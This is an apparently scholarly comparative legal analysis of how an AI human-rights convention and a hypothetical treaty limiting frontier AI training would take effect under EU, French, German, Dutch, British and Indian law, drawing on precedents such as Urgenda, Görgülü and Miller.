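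A litigant could still ask a court to interpret other laws in light of the convention. If a landlord's software rejects a tenant, the tenant can complain to a regulator under the AI Act, but the act's right to an explanation of an individual decision covers only systems on its high-risk list, which does not include private tenant screening. Article 14 of the convention is broader. It requires parties to give people enough information to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed, if the system could significantly affect human rights. A judge could rely on Article 14 to interpret a national disclosure rule broadly.

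The gain would probably be small, because EU data protection law already gives people some of this information. In a February 2025 ruling on an Austrian case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that a person is entitled to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result.

The greatest gap is compensation. The AI Act gives injured people no right to it, and in 2025 the Commission withdrew a separate draft law on liability for AI. People can claim compensation under data protection law. New product liability rules will also cover software from 9 December 2026, but only for harm such as injury or damaged property, not for discrimination. De Conca argues in *Retroactive Implementation* that the AI Act is the wrong instrument for the convention because it is a product safety law, and that technical and procedural controls are a poor way to protect human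 rights. The Commission says in its proposal that the act already covers the convention's principles. That is plausible for risk assessment and transparency, but De Conca's objection is convincing on remedies.

### If the EU weakens the AI Act

The act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Council gave final approval to the amendments on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness reported in *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

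On that timetable, the convention could come into force before the rules that the EU named in its declaration apply. Another party could complain that the EU was not keeping its promise. The EU would answer that data protection, equality and consumer law fill the gap, and that the convention leaves the choice of measures to each party. The EU could also amend its declaration, which the convention allows at any time. The convention provides for settling disputes only by negotiation or other peaceful means that the parties agree on, so a complaint might never reach a court.

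A private person would have little chance of getting the amendments struck down. Without direct effect, the convention could invalidate an EU law only under two exceptions, which the Court of Justice recognised in trade cases from 1989 and 1991. The law must either expressly refer to the agreement or be meant to carry out a particular obligation in it. Neither exception fits the AI Act well. Negotiators finished the convention and the EU finished the act at almost the same time in the summer of 2024, as Presno Linera and Meuwese (2025) note in *Regulating AI from Europe*, so the act was not written to carry out the convention. The EU could change this by amending the act to refer to specific articles of the convention.

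A challenger would do better to rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which outranks both the convention and the AI Act and guarantees an effective remedy. But the Charter does not require every safeguard in the AI Act. If lawmakers removed safeguards that it does not require, the convention would mainly help judges interpret the remaining rules.

### Why a limit on frontier AI would probably need 27 ratifications

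It would be harder to determine who may conclude a treaty that limits AI training, because under the Treaty on European Union, the other founding treaty, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Both the convention and the AI Act exclude national security, and the Council's decision bars the Commission from discussing it in the Conference of the Parties. The decision also provides that the EU and its governments will assess future AI agreements individually, so the convention sets no precedent for concluding them without the member states.

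Without a military exception, clause 1 of the example agreement would limit models trained for the French or Polish armed forces, and clause 2 would let inspectors into the data centres that train them. The EU could argue that it alone has authority over most of the subject, because the AI Act already imposes special duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models, generally those trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. But the act does not cap training, and it does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes. The example agreement would therefore probably be a mixed agreement, which both the EU and its member states have to join.

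A nuclear inspection agreement that came into force in 1977 is a good precedent because its parties include Euratom, the European nuclear energy community, as well as several European states and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Every EU member state is a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the EU is not. If an AI treaty followed that second model, *Intertanko* suggests that it would not bind the EU's institutions, even though it bound all 27 states. Negotiators who want the Commission and the Court of Justice to enforce it should include a clause that allows the EU to join.

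Mixed agreements can take a long time to ratify. The EU and Canada signed CETA in October 2016, after the Belgian region of Wallonia held up Belgium's consent. Cyprus's parliament voted against it in 2020, as the French Senate did in 2024. By October 2024, eight years after the signing, ten of the 27 member states had still not ratified it.

Most of CETA has nevertheless applied since September 2017, because Article 218 lets the Council apply an agreement provisionally once the EU has signed it. Provisional application can cover only matters within the EU's own powers, so CETA's investment tribunals still had to wait for every member state to ratify. An AI treaty could start the same way, with its limit applying to commercial developers first. The parts about armed forces would have to wait for ratification, and the United States or China might refuse to limit its own military models in the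 meantime.

Governments could avoid the delay by limiting clause 1 to commercial models. The Council could then argue for the EU to conclude the agreement alone, and approve it by qualified majority. But a country could move a prohibited training run into a defence ministry, which would defeat much of the treaty's purpose.

### The example agreement in an EU court

Suppose that the EU and all its member states joined the example agreement and that its text did not mention direct effect.

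| Clause | Direct effect | How the EU would carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training limit | Unlikely, because governments must still prohibit the runs | An EU regulation for companies, national laws for armed forces |
| 2. Inspections | Unlikely, because the clause gives no rights to private people | An EU regulation with safeguards for business premises, national laws for military sites |
| 3. Incident notices | No, because governments owe them to one another | Reports that the AI Act already requires from developers of the largest models |
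| 4. Lower limits | Possible in principle, but of little use without a rule for companies | A quick procedure for changing the regulation |
| 5. Remedy | Uncertain | Courts applying the clause itself, or reading existing law in its light |
| 6. Withdrawal | No, because only the parties can use it | Formal notice |

The EU has a practical advantage with clause 1 because the Council and the Parliament could impose the limit on every commercial developer in the EU with one law. A regulation, the strongest kind of EU statute, applies to companies in all 27 countries without national legislation.

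Clause 4 would have more force in the EU than in the United States, where a federal appeals court treated later decisions under the ozone treaty as political commitments. In *Sevince* (1990), a case involving a Turkish worker in the Netherlands, the Court of Justice held that decisions by a council set up under the agreement with Turkey are part of EU law and can have direct effect. A lower limit set by the technical body would therefore bind the EU's institutions without a new ratification, though a company could lawfully continue under the old limit until the EU changed its regulation. The EU could make that change quickly by following the AI Act, which lets the Commission adjust the 10^25 threshold unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

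Opponents could ask the Court for an opinion on clause 4 before the EU joined. In 2019 the Court approved CETA's investment tribunals partly because they could not overrule the level of public protection the EU had chosen democratically. A technical body that set a binding limit without the EU's consent would have more power than those tribunals. The Court might accept this because the body's decisions would only tighten protection, but the clause would be much safer if each party could object within a fixed period.

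European judges would find Clause 5 as vague as American judges would, and the Court of Justice might decide, as in *Intertanko*, that a security treaty is not meant to create rights for individuals. Even then, under the bear case, judges would have to interpret national procedural rules in the injured person's favour as far as possible.

National judges would also decide some questions of direct effect. In a 2007 case about WTO patent rules, which bind both the EU and its member states, the Court of Justice held that whether a provision has direct effect depends on national law in fields where the EU has not legislated. If a French company claimed treaty rights in a dispute over an inspection of a military data centre, a French court would therefore probably decide under French law whether the provision had direct effect.

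## Constitutional rank: treaties in France, Germany and the Netherlands

If EU law does not settle the force of the example agreement, as it probably would not for limits on military AI, courts would look to each member state's constitution. The French and Dutch constitutions rank treaties above statutes under certain conditions. The German constitution gives them the same rank as statutes, so a later parliament can pass laws that depart from them.

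### France: above statutes, on conditions

Under Article 55 of the French constitution, a treaty that France has ratified and published prevails over statutes, provided the other party applies it too. French courts were slow to enforce this rule against statutes passed after the treaty. In January 1975 the Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes are constitutional, refused to review whether they comply with treaties.

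Four months later the Cour de cassation, the highest court for civil and criminal cases, took on the task in *Jacques Vabre*. A coffee company had imported instant coffee from the Netherlands and paid a higher tax on it than French manufacturers paid on theirs. The 1957 treaty that founded the European Economic Community banned such discrimination, and the court applied it even though the tax came from a later customs code. The customs service objected that the Dutch might not be complying with the treaty, and the court replied that the treaty had its own procedure for dealing with breaches.

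The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, followed only in *Nicolo* (1989). Until then, it had refused to check a statute against an older treaty. In *Nicolo*, a voter asked it to annul the French elections to the European Parliament because citizens from the overseas territories had taken part. The court compared the 1977 election statute with the older treaty, found no conflict and rejected his request.

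A person who relies on a treaty must also show that the particular clause has direct effect. The Conseil d'État set out the leading test in 2012, in a case that GISTI, an immigrant support group, brought against a 2008 decree on the right to housing. The court held that a clause has direct effect if it is not meant solely to govern relations between states and needs no further measure to affect individuals. The decree made many foreigners wait two years before they could claim the right to housing, and it excluded some categories of workers entirely. An International Labour Organization (ILO) convention requires each member state to treat migrant workers no less favourably than its own nationals in housing. The court found that the ILO clause met the test and annulled the contested part of the decree.

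The court added that a clause can have direct effect even if it places duties only on states. In the ILO convention, each state "undertakes" to apply equal treatment. The US Supreme Court in *Medellín* read much the same verb as a promise of future action. The French judges instead considered whether the clause required further action, and it did not, because equal treatment can begin at once.

Clause 1 of the example agreement would probably fail this test, as in an EU court, because the state still has to issue the prohibition. Clause 5 meets the first condition because it concerns people's rights, but it is so vague that it is doubtful whether it meets the second. In the housing case, judges could compare foreigners with French citizens, but clause 5 offers no such comparison. A clause that fails the test is of little use in a French court, whatever its rank. According to the official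 summary of the ruling, nobody can rely on such a clause to challenge a decree or have a statute set aside.

In France, a treaty faces most of its constitutional risk before ratification. Under Article 54, the president, the prime minister, the head of either house of parliament, or 60 members of either house can ask the Constitutional Council whether a treaty conflicts with the constitution. If it does, France may ratify it only after amending the constitution. The Council looks in particular for clauses that affect "the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty". Two of its decisions bear on the example agreement.

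- In 1999 it objected to a power in the statute of the International Criminal Court that let the prosecutor gather some evidence in France without French officials present. Clause 2, on inspectors in data centres, does not mention an escort, so it invites the same objection. Guaranteeing one would probably remove the problem.
- In 1997 it objected to an EU treaty under which governments could later switch to majority voting on asylum and border controls without a new ratification. Clause 4 lets a technical body tighten the limit without France's consent. If the limit covers the armed forces, the intrusion on sovereignty is at least as great.

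France amended its constitution in both cases and then ratified.

### Germany: level with statutes

Article 59(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, requires parliament to approve important treaties by a federal statute. That statute permits ratification and brings the treaty into German law with the same rank as other federal statutes.

Judges cannot disregard a treaty merely because it ranks low. The leading case concerned Kazim Görgülü, a Turkish citizen whose son was born in Germany in 1999. The mother gave the baby up for adoption the next day without telling the authorities who the father was. In February 2004 the European Court of Human Rights, which interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, held that Germany had violated Görgülü's right to family life and must at least let him see the boy. A local court then allowed him a two-hour visit every Saturday. The higher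 regional court in Naumburg cancelled the visits, reasoning that the European Court's judgment bound Germany as a state but not its courts.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 14 October 2004* rejected that reasoning. The convention has the force of a federal statute, so it binds every German authority within its powers. Judges must take the convention and the Strasbourg judgments into account as far as accepted methods of interpretation allow, and must explain any departure. The duty stops where compliance would clearly conflict with a statute or the constitution, including the fundamental rights of other people, such as the child and his foster parents. In 2005 the Constitutional Court also overturned the Naumburg court's refusal to give Görgülü custody, which rested on the same reasoning.

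*Görgülü* also stated that parliament may exceptionally disregard a treaty if that is the only way to avoid violating the constitution's fundamental principles. Many tax lawyers took this to mean that parliament may not do so otherwise. The question arose in a case about a 1985 tax treaty with Turkey, which exempted wages that German residents earned in Turkey from German tax. In 2003 the German parliament provided that, "irrespective of" any such treaty, the exemption would apply only if the worker proved that they had paid the foreign tax or that the other country had waived it. A married couple had no such proof for the husband's 2004 Turkish wages, so the tax office taxed those wages. The Federal Finance Court thought the new rule unconstitutional and referred it to the Federal Constitutional Court.

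The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* upheld the rule that a treaty with the rank of a statute gives way to a later statute, as any older statute would. The court's main argument was that democracy requires voters to be able to change the law by electing a new parliament. Parliament also cannot terminate a treaty, a power that belongs to the executive, so it would lose control of the subject for good if it could not legislate against the treaty. The constitution's openness to international law helps judges interpret statutes but does not put treaties above them. Judges presume that parliament means to keep Germany's treaty commitments unless it clearly states otherwise, as it had done in this case.

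Justice Doris König dissented and called the majority's view outdated. She would have weighed democracy against the rule of law, which for her includes keeping treaty commitments that parliament approved. Her test considers how important and urgent the new statute is, how it affects people who benefit from the treaty, the consequences of the breach for Germany, and whether Germany had a lawful way out. Germany did have one, because it could have given notice to end the treaty in 2003. When it gave notice in 2009, it obtained a new treaty that allowed it to tax such income. She would therefore have struck the rule down. Giegerich (2016), in *Völkerrechtsfreundlichkeit "light"*, also criticized the majority's decision, finding "much shadow and little light" in it.

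The majority's reading fits the constitution's text better, since Article 25 gives precedence over statutes only to the general rules of international law, which are mainly customary law. König's argument is strongest where a treaty is easy to leave, and the example agreement requires only 12 months' notice. Her test would require parliament to press the government to give notice before legislating against the training limit, unless the matter could not wait. The majority would let parliament pass a statute permitting larger training runs "irrespective of" the agreement. German developers could then lawfully exceed the limit immediately, but Germany would be in breach towards every other party.

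Clause 4 of the agreement could have a stronger position under Article 24, which lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation and give the organisation's rules precedence over German law. If parliament used Article 24 for clause 4, German courts could apply a lower limit directly. An ordinary approving statute would not have that effect.

### The Netherlands: treaties that bind everyone

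Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, published provisions of treaties and of decisions by international organisations bind everyone if their content is suited to doing so. Article 94 requires courts to refuse to apply any statute that conflicts with such a provision, whether the statute is older or newer. Dutch courts may not review acts of parliament against the constitution, so they often protect rights by applying treaties where courts elsewhere would apply constitutional rights.

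The closest precedent for clause 1 is a Dutch dispute over smoking in cafés. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention obliges states to adopt measures that protect people from smoke in indoor public places. The Netherlands banned smoking in cafés in 2008 but in 2011 exempted those under 70 square metres with no staff. An anti-smoking group sued. In a document of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, the government argued that the convention's clause did not bind everyone, because neither its text nor its history showed that the parties had meant it to.

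The Dutch Supreme Court ruled for the group on 10 October 2014. It found the requirement detailed enough to apply directly and override a conflicting national rule, according to Tobacco Control Laws, a database of tobacco litigation. The responsible minister told parliament that the exemption lost its force that day (van Rijn, 2014, in *Verduidelijking van de rookverboden in de Tabakswet*). In 2016 a lower court in The Hague held that the same clause had no direct effect, according to a University of Groningen summary. But the Supreme Court upheld its own view in 2019 and also struck down the exception for separate smoking rooms, again with immediate effect (Tweede Kamer, *Tabaksbeleid*, 2019).

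Like clause 1, the tobacco clause requires states to act, but clause 1 is more precise because it contains a number. If the Dutch parliament enacted the training limit but exempted university laboratories, a court could well strike down the exemption. A court would find it harder to apply clause 1 if parliament had enacted nothing. In the smoking cases, a general ban already existed and covered the cafés once the exemption was gone.

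### Urgenda and the missing statute

Dutch courts can order the state to act when it has not done enough to meet a treaty obligation, as *Urgenda* shows. The environmental foundation Urgenda sued to make the state cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. In December 2019 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands upheld an order to reduce them by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. No treaty set that figure for the Netherlands. The court based the order on Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protect life and private and family life and do not mention the climate.

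The court reached the figure in several steps. Strasbourg case law already obliged states to take suitable measures against a real and immediate risk to life, even if the harm was decades away and threatened a whole population. The state accepted that dangerous climate change was such a threat. The court held that the state had to do "its part" despite its small share of world emissions, because otherwise every country could use the same excuse.

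The size of that part is normally a political question, but the court held that judges may enforce a minimum if there is enough international agreement on one. It found that agreement in a 2007 report by the UN's climate science panel, which gave a range of 25% to 40% for developed countries, and in years of climate conference decisions that repeated it. Those decisions were not binding, but Strasbourg judges also use non-binding texts to interpret the convention. The state had aimed for 30% until 2011 and could not explain why 20% had become enough. The court therefore held it to 25%, the bottom of the range.

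The state also objected that the order amounted to a command to legislate. The court agreed that judges may not order parliament to pass a law with particular content, but held that they may set a goal and leave the means open. International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands (Supreme Court, 2019)* lists the order as implemented.

For clause 1, the reasoning carries over quite well once the Netherlands has ratified the agreement. Judges would already have a figure, and a government that had accepted the limit would struggle to deny the danger behind it. If parliament then passed no statute, a foundation could ask a court to order the state to prevent runs above the limit by a certain date, leaving the method to the state. The order would bind only the state, so the AI company could lawfully continue until the state acted.

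Without such an agreement, the same lawsuit would probably fail. Governments have not spent years endorsing a common ceiling on AI training, and the AI Act sets none. The Dutch Supreme Court also called the climate case exceptional and relied on facts the state did not dispute. An AI treaty that many countries had ratified but the Netherlands had not would help a claimant more, because it could serve as evidence of an international minimum.

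The court's account of Article 13 of the human rights convention, which also promises an "effective remedy", is more useful for clause 5 than the emissions order. A remedy is effective if it prevents or ends the violation or gives adequate redress, and serious violations call for both. A Dutch judge could read clause 5 the same way and, for example, order a ministry to stop using a discriminatory system and compensate the people it had harmed. German judges have a similar starting point, since *Görgülü* treats the duty in Article 13 as federal law that binds the whole state. Both courts were dealing with violations by the state, however, so it is much less certain in either country that clause 5 would let someone sue a private developer.

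### Where the agreement would be easiest to defeat

An AI company would have its best chance of a successful legal challenge in France, before ratification. The company could not refer the agreement to the Constitutional Council, but it would need to persuade only 60 deputies or 60 senators to do so, and clauses 2 and 4 give them real arguments. If the Council agreed with them, the government could not ratify without a constitutional amendment, which normally takes three fifths of the votes cast in a joint session of parliament. After ratification, the company's prospects would be poorer in all three countries. It could challenge the implementing statute under the French or German constitution, or in the Netherlands under the property right in the human rights convention, but courts generally give legislatures wide latitude to regulate dangerous industries.

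A citizen who opposed the agreement would do best in Germany, where individuals can bring a constitutional complaint against the statute approving a treaty. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled on such complaints, among other cases, in its *Judgment of 30 June 2009* on the EU's Lisbon Treaty. It accepted the treaty but held up ratification until parliament had strengthened its own role in EU decisions. In 2016 opponents of CETA sought an injunction against German approval, and the judges had to decide overnight on a text of nearly 500 pages, according to the constitutional law blog I-CONnect. They refused the injunction but required, among other things, that decisions by CETA's joint committee have enough democratic backing. The same requirement would apply to clause 4.

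A later parliament could also override the limit most easily in Germany, where one clearly worded statute is enough. Such a statute could not override any part of the limit that the EU had enacted as a regulation, because EU law prevails over national statutes. A French parliament would be freer than Article 55 suggests, because if clause 1 has no direct effect, no French court could use it to set aside a statute permitting larger runs. A Dutch parliament that passed the same statute would run the greatest risk of losing in court, since the smoking cases allow judges to enforce a clause that requires states to act.

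## Dualism: treaties in the United Kingdom

In the United Kingdom, a treaty has no force in court until Parliament enacts it, so a treaty alone neither gives anyone rights nor takes any away. British judges could not have struck down the smoking exemption for small cafés as Dutch judges could, since the Dutch power to do so came from a rule that a treaty can override a statute. Ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers the Crown still holds without a statute. But the Crown has had no power to change the law since the seventeenth century, and only Parliament can do that. If ratification turned a treaty into law, ministers could legislate by making agreements with foreign governments.

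### The debts of the Tin Council

The leading case on this rule arose from a collapse in the tin market. The London-based International Tin Council, which operated under a treaty among 23 states and the European Economic Community, supported the price of tin by buying the metal when it became cheap. In October 1985 it announced that it could not meet its obligations of many millions of pounds. Brokers and banks sued the council's member governments. One of the brokers, J. H. Rayner, held an unpaid arbitration award of about £16 million.

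In *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd. v. Australia* (1989), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dismissed every claim by the International Tin Council's creditors against its member governments. The creditors mainly argued that the council was only a name under which the governments traded. But a British order of 1972 had given it the "legal capacities of a body corporate", so the judges treated it as a separate legal person and held that the governments were not parties to its contracts.

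The creditors also argued that international law makes member states liable for an organisation's debts. Lord Templeman found no plausible evidence of such a rule and held that a British court could not have enforced it anyway. He also held that the creditors could not use the treaty to contradict the order, because Parliament had never passed a statute making the treaty part of domestic law. "English judges cannot meddle with unincorporated treaties," he wrote. Lord Griffiths agreed with regret. He thought the creditors had suffered a grave injustice and the governments should pay, but that only diplomacy could make them.

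The technical body in the example agreement could leave people in the same position. If its inspectors ruined equipment in a British data centre, the owner could not rely on the agreement to sue the member governments, and the body itself might be immune from suit, as the Tin Council largely was. Parliament would have to pass a statute giving the owner a claim.

### Why leaving the European Union took a statute

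After the June 2016 referendum, the government planned to notify the EU under Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union that the UK was leaving. It argued that the power to make treaties includes the power to end them. Gina Miller and Deir dos Santos sued to stop ministers from giving notice without an act of Parliament, and the UK Supreme Court ruled for them by eight votes to three in *R (Miller) v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2017).

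The majority accepted the general rule that ministers may leave a treaty without asking Parliament, and that courts do not review the decision. The EU treaties were different because the European Communities Act 1972 had made EU law a source of British law. EU institutions could therefore make rules that applied in the country without further legislation and overrode its statutes. Both sides assumed that ministers could not withdraw notice to leave once they had given it, so giving notice would inevitably cut off a source of law and remove rights that people could use in British courts.

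The government replied that the 1972 act gave effect only to such EU rights as existed "from time to time", and that after withdrawal there would be none. Lord Reed, dissenting, agreed. The majority answered with the government's own metaphor of the act as a pipe that carried EU law into the country. EU institutions could change what flowed through the pipe, but only Parliament could remove it. The commentary *Brexit Judgment* quotes Lord Hughes, another dissenter, as saying that two well-understood constitutional rules pointed in opposite directions.

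The House of Commons had already passed a resolution calling on ministers to give notice, but the court held that they needed a statute. Parliament passed a very short one in March 2017.

*Miller* prevents ministers from changing domestic law on their own, so it limits their power to leave a treaty only when a statute has made that treaty a source of domestic law. The government left the European Free Trade Association in 1972 without a statute, and the court distinguished that case mainly because membership had given nobody rights that British courts would enforce. An AI agreement that Parliament never enacted would be in the same position, so ministers could ratify it and give notice of withdrawal a year later.

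The court also ruled on the Sewel Convention, under which Westminster does not normally legislate on matters devolved to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland without the consent of their legislatures. The Scottish and Welsh governments wanted a say on withdrawal, but the court held unanimously that the convention is political and that judges cannot enforce it, even though Parliament had recorded it in a statute in 2016. Before enacting clause 5 and giving patients a claim over AI systems in Scottish hospitals, Westminster would normally ask for the Scottish Parliament's consent, but the act would be valid without it.

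### Parliament's 21 days

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which turned a practice dating from 1924 into law, requires ministers to lay most treaties before both Houses of Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying them. If neither House votes against ratification, the government may go ahead. If only the Lords votes against, the government can still ratify once a minister has explained why it should. If the Commons votes against, the minister must give the same explanation and wait another 21 sitting days, during which the Commons can object again. In law, the Commons can block a treaty indefinitely by repeating its objection. A minister can skip the procedure in exceptional cases, but not once either House has voted against the treaty.

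Parliament hardly uses these powers. PoliticsHome counts a single vote against a treaty under the act, in January 2024, when the Lords opposed the agreement to send asylum seekers to Rwanda. The government ratified the agreement three months later. In a March 2026 debate, Lord Goldsmith, the outgoing chair of the Lords committee that examines treaties, called the Commons' power "more theoretical than real" because governments tend to refuse time for a debate, and without a debate there can be no vote (Hansard, *Treaty Scrutiny in Westminster (International Agreements Committee Report)*, 2026).

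The Lords also have little time to examine treaties. Goldsmith's committee had just over three weeks to report on the agreement with Mauritius over the Chagos Islands, whereas it usually gets three to four months for a free trade agreement. It would not be entitled to that longer period for an AI agreement. The committee asked ministers to accept reasoned requests for one extension of up to 21 days unless there were compelling reasons to refuse, but the government did not agree.

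Ministers can avoid the procedure by making a commitment non-binding. The act would not cover an incident channel like the one between Washington and Beijing, and ministers have no legal duty even to tell Parliament about such an arrangement, according to the UK Parliament's *Scrutiny of international agreements*. The United States requires its government to disclose some non-binding arrangements.

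The act does not cover withdrawal, so it gives Parliament no vote or waiting period when ministers decide to leave a treaty. The Public Law Project (2021), a legal charity, argued that Parliament's role in leaving treaties should be similar to its role in joining them.

### How an unenacted treaty can still matter

British judges use treaties that Parliament has not enacted to interpret ambiguous statutes. They presume that Parliament means to keep the country's international promises, so they prefer the meaning that fits the treaty. The House of Lords set the limits of this presumption in *Brind* (1991). In 1988 the home secretary had banned broadcasters from airing the voices of people who spoke for the Irish Republican Army, Sinn Féin and other groups. Journalists challenged the ban, relying on the European Convention on Human Rights, which the United Kingdom had ratified but not yet enacted.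 The judges held that a statute is not ambiguous merely because it gives a minister wide discretion, and that courts would be enacting the convention themselves if they made ministers follow it whenever they used such a power.

Lord Oliver also said in the Tin Council case that if two parties write a treaty's terms into their contract, a court will interpret those terms as part of the contract. A ministry buying AI services could therefore bind a developer to the training limit without a statute, but only if the developer wanted the contract.

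If a minister claims to have followed a treaty, a challenger can also try to argue that the minister misunderstood it. In *Launder* (1997), an extradition case, the House of Lords accepted that a court may check this, but three later cases have made such challenges much harder.

*SC* (2021) was a challenge to the rule that generally limits child tax credit to two children per family. The claimants argued that the rule was discriminatory and cited the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which the UK has ratified but which Parliament had not made part of the law they were challenging. Lord Reed, for a unanimous Supreme Court of seven justices, held that domestic courts cannot decide whether the UK has broken a treaty that Parliament has not enacted. The European Court of Human Rights uses other treaties to interpret the European Convention on Human Rights, and British judges may take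 that into account, but they may not rule on whether the UK has complied with those treaties.

The case on Heathrow's third runway depended on a statute that required ministers to explain how they had taken account of "Government policy" on climate change when they approved the runway plan in 2018. The Court of Appeal held that this policy included the Paris Agreement, partly because ministers had publicly promised to act on it. In December 2020 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the decision. It held that "policy" in this statute meant carefully formulated written statements, and that neither ratifying the agreement nor the ministers' remarks in Parliament met that standard.

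In September 2024 the government suspended licences to export military equipment that Israel might use in Gaza, because it had assessed that Israel was not committed to complying with international humanitarian law. It exempted parts that British firms supply to a shared international pool of spares for the F-35 fighter, after the defence secretary advised that even a brief interruption would have a profound impact on international peace and security. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, argued that the exemption broke the Geneva Conventions, the Genocide Convention and the Arms Trade Treaty. Al-Haq needed a domestic foothold, meaning a rule of British law that would let a judge apply those treaties. It pointed to the government's export criteria, under which ministers will not grant a licence inconsistent with the Arms Trade Treaty.

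The High Court rejected the claim in June 2025. It held that neither the export criteria nor a minister's statement that a decision complies with international law lets a court test whether it does. On a contentious point that affected foreign relations, a judge could at most ask whether the government's view was tenable. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November 2025 in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025). The GLAN legal network, which campaigned against the exports, acknowledges that the case can go no further in the courts.

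GLAN also reports that the appeal judges found the issue unsuitable for a court, but their decision was narrower. Their main ground was that the minister had openly departed from the export criteria, so there was no policy left to enforce, and they accepted for the sake of argument that they might have described the limits of judicial review differently. A minister who claims to be applying a policy that refers to a treaty might still be held to it, but can avoid that risk by announcing an exception. A minister could escape AI guidance that promised to respect the example agreement in the same way.

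### The Chemical Weapons Act as a model

The government usually waits for any necessary statute before it ratifies a treaty, so that the country is not in breach from the start. It ratified the treaty of accession to the European Communities one day after the 1972 act became law. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, and the government ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in May.

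The act makes it a crime, punishable by life imprisonment, to use, develop, produce or possess a chemical weapon, and the ban also applies to British citizens abroad. Anyone who wants to make or keep the most dangerous listed chemicals needs a licence. The act defines inspectors' powers by referring to the convention. Once a minister issues an authorisation for a named area, the international inspectors have the rights of entry and access set out in the convention's annex on verification. Obstructing them is an offence, and nobody may challenge the validity of the authorisation in court until the inspection is over, whereas an American owner can insist on a warrant.

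### What the six clauses would require

Parliament had passed no statute limiting AI training by the end of 2025. The Labour government had promised in 2024 to regulate the companies that build the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill. The laws that applied to AI were general ones, such as data protection and equality law. The AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models under voluntary arrangements with their developers.

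Clause 1 would therefore need a new act. Ministers could simply instruct the armed forces not to exceed the limit, but they have no similar power over companies. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 would require a real emergency and would lapse after 30 days unless ministers made new ones. The new act should also state that it binds the Crown, because courts presume that a statute does not. Without that provision, the defence ministry could train larger models once a minister changed the instruction.

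The legislation implementing clause 2 could copy the Chemical Weapons Act. Ministers would also have to give the technical body legal capacity and immunities, which they can do by an order that both Houses approve, as with the Tin Council. As in the United States, clause 3 needs a statute only to make companies report incidents.

Parliament could give clause 4 automatic effect by enacting whatever limit the technical body sets "from time to time", the technique it used for EU law. The same approach would raise serious constitutional doubts in the United States and France. Alternatively, Parliament could let a minister adopt each new limit by regulations, which would keep the final decision in the UK. The 2010 act would offer little protection here because it excludes decisions made under a treaty unless they amend the treaty, and it covers amendments only if the UK has to ratify them.

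The choice about clause 4 would also affect clause 6. If the act stated the limit as a figure, withdrawal would leave British law unchanged, and ministers could give notice on their own authority. If the act instead adopted whatever limit the agreement required, withdrawal would leave the act with no limit to enforce. A company or campaign group could then argue from *Miller* that ministers needed a statute to give notice, especially since the court repeated that ministers may not use the prerogative to frustrate an act of Parliament. The government would reply that *Miller* depended on the unique status of EU law. Parliament could avoid the dispute by expressly requiring its approval for withdrawal.

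Clause 5 matters most for the Framework Convention, which the United Kingdom signed in September 2024. To ratify the convention, ministers would have to lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days. They could argue that existing law already fulfils the convention's qualified promise of remedies. Clause 5 is unqualified, so under it someone wronged by a private developer whose conduct broke no existing British law would need a new right to sue.

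### What the Human Rights Act adds

The Human Rights Act 1998 gives effect to most of the European Convention on Human Rights. A citizen can sue a public authority that violates those rights, for example by using a discriminatory AI system to decide on benefits, and can sometimes get damages. The act mostly does not apply to private companies. It also leaves out Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, so a British judge could not rely on that article as directly as a Dutch or German judge could. The act expressly excludes claims that ministers should have proposed legislation to Parliament, which would be a further obstacle to a lawsuit like *Urgenda*, in which the courts ordered the Dutch state to cut emissions.

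An AI company could argue that the training limit interferes with its property or its freedom of expression. It would probably lose the property argument, because in 2016 the Court of Appeal upheld rules that required plain cigarette packets and gave tobacco companies no compensation for their trademarks. An objection to the inspections would be stronger, since the European Court of Human Rights held in 2002 that French officials had violated the rights of construction companies by searching their offices without a judge's warrant. Even if the company won, the courts could not strike down the act. They would have to interpret it compatibly with human rights as far as possible. If that failed, the higher courts could declare it incompatible but would still have to apply it.

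Parliament could repeal the act by an ordinary majority, and the Lords could normally delay the repeal by only about a year. Parliament could also pass a later statute that plainly allowed larger training runs. Judges would apply that statute even though it broke the agreement, as German judges would in the same position.

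## Dualism and the use of treaties by judges: India

India kept Britain's dualist rule on treaties, but its written constitution guarantees fundamental rights, and its judges can strike down statutes that violate them. In deciding what those rights require, the Supreme Court has used treaties that Parliament never enacted. British courts have hardly any equivalent way to use such treaties.

### What the constitution provides

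Article 51(c) of the constitution directs the state to "foster respect for international law and treaty obligations". It is one of the directive principles, which guide the government but cannot be enforced by any court. Article 73 gives the central government executive power over every subject on which Parliament can make laws. List I, Parliament's own list of subjects, includes entering into treaties and implementing them. Ministers can therefore conclude a treaty on their own authority.

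Parliament could use its powers under List I to pass a law requiring its approval for treaties. In 2002 a national commission reviewing the constitution recommended a law to regulate treaty-making, and individual members have introduced bills to do so, but none had become law by the end of 2025. Unlike the British government, the Indian government does not have to lay a treaty before Parliament and wait.

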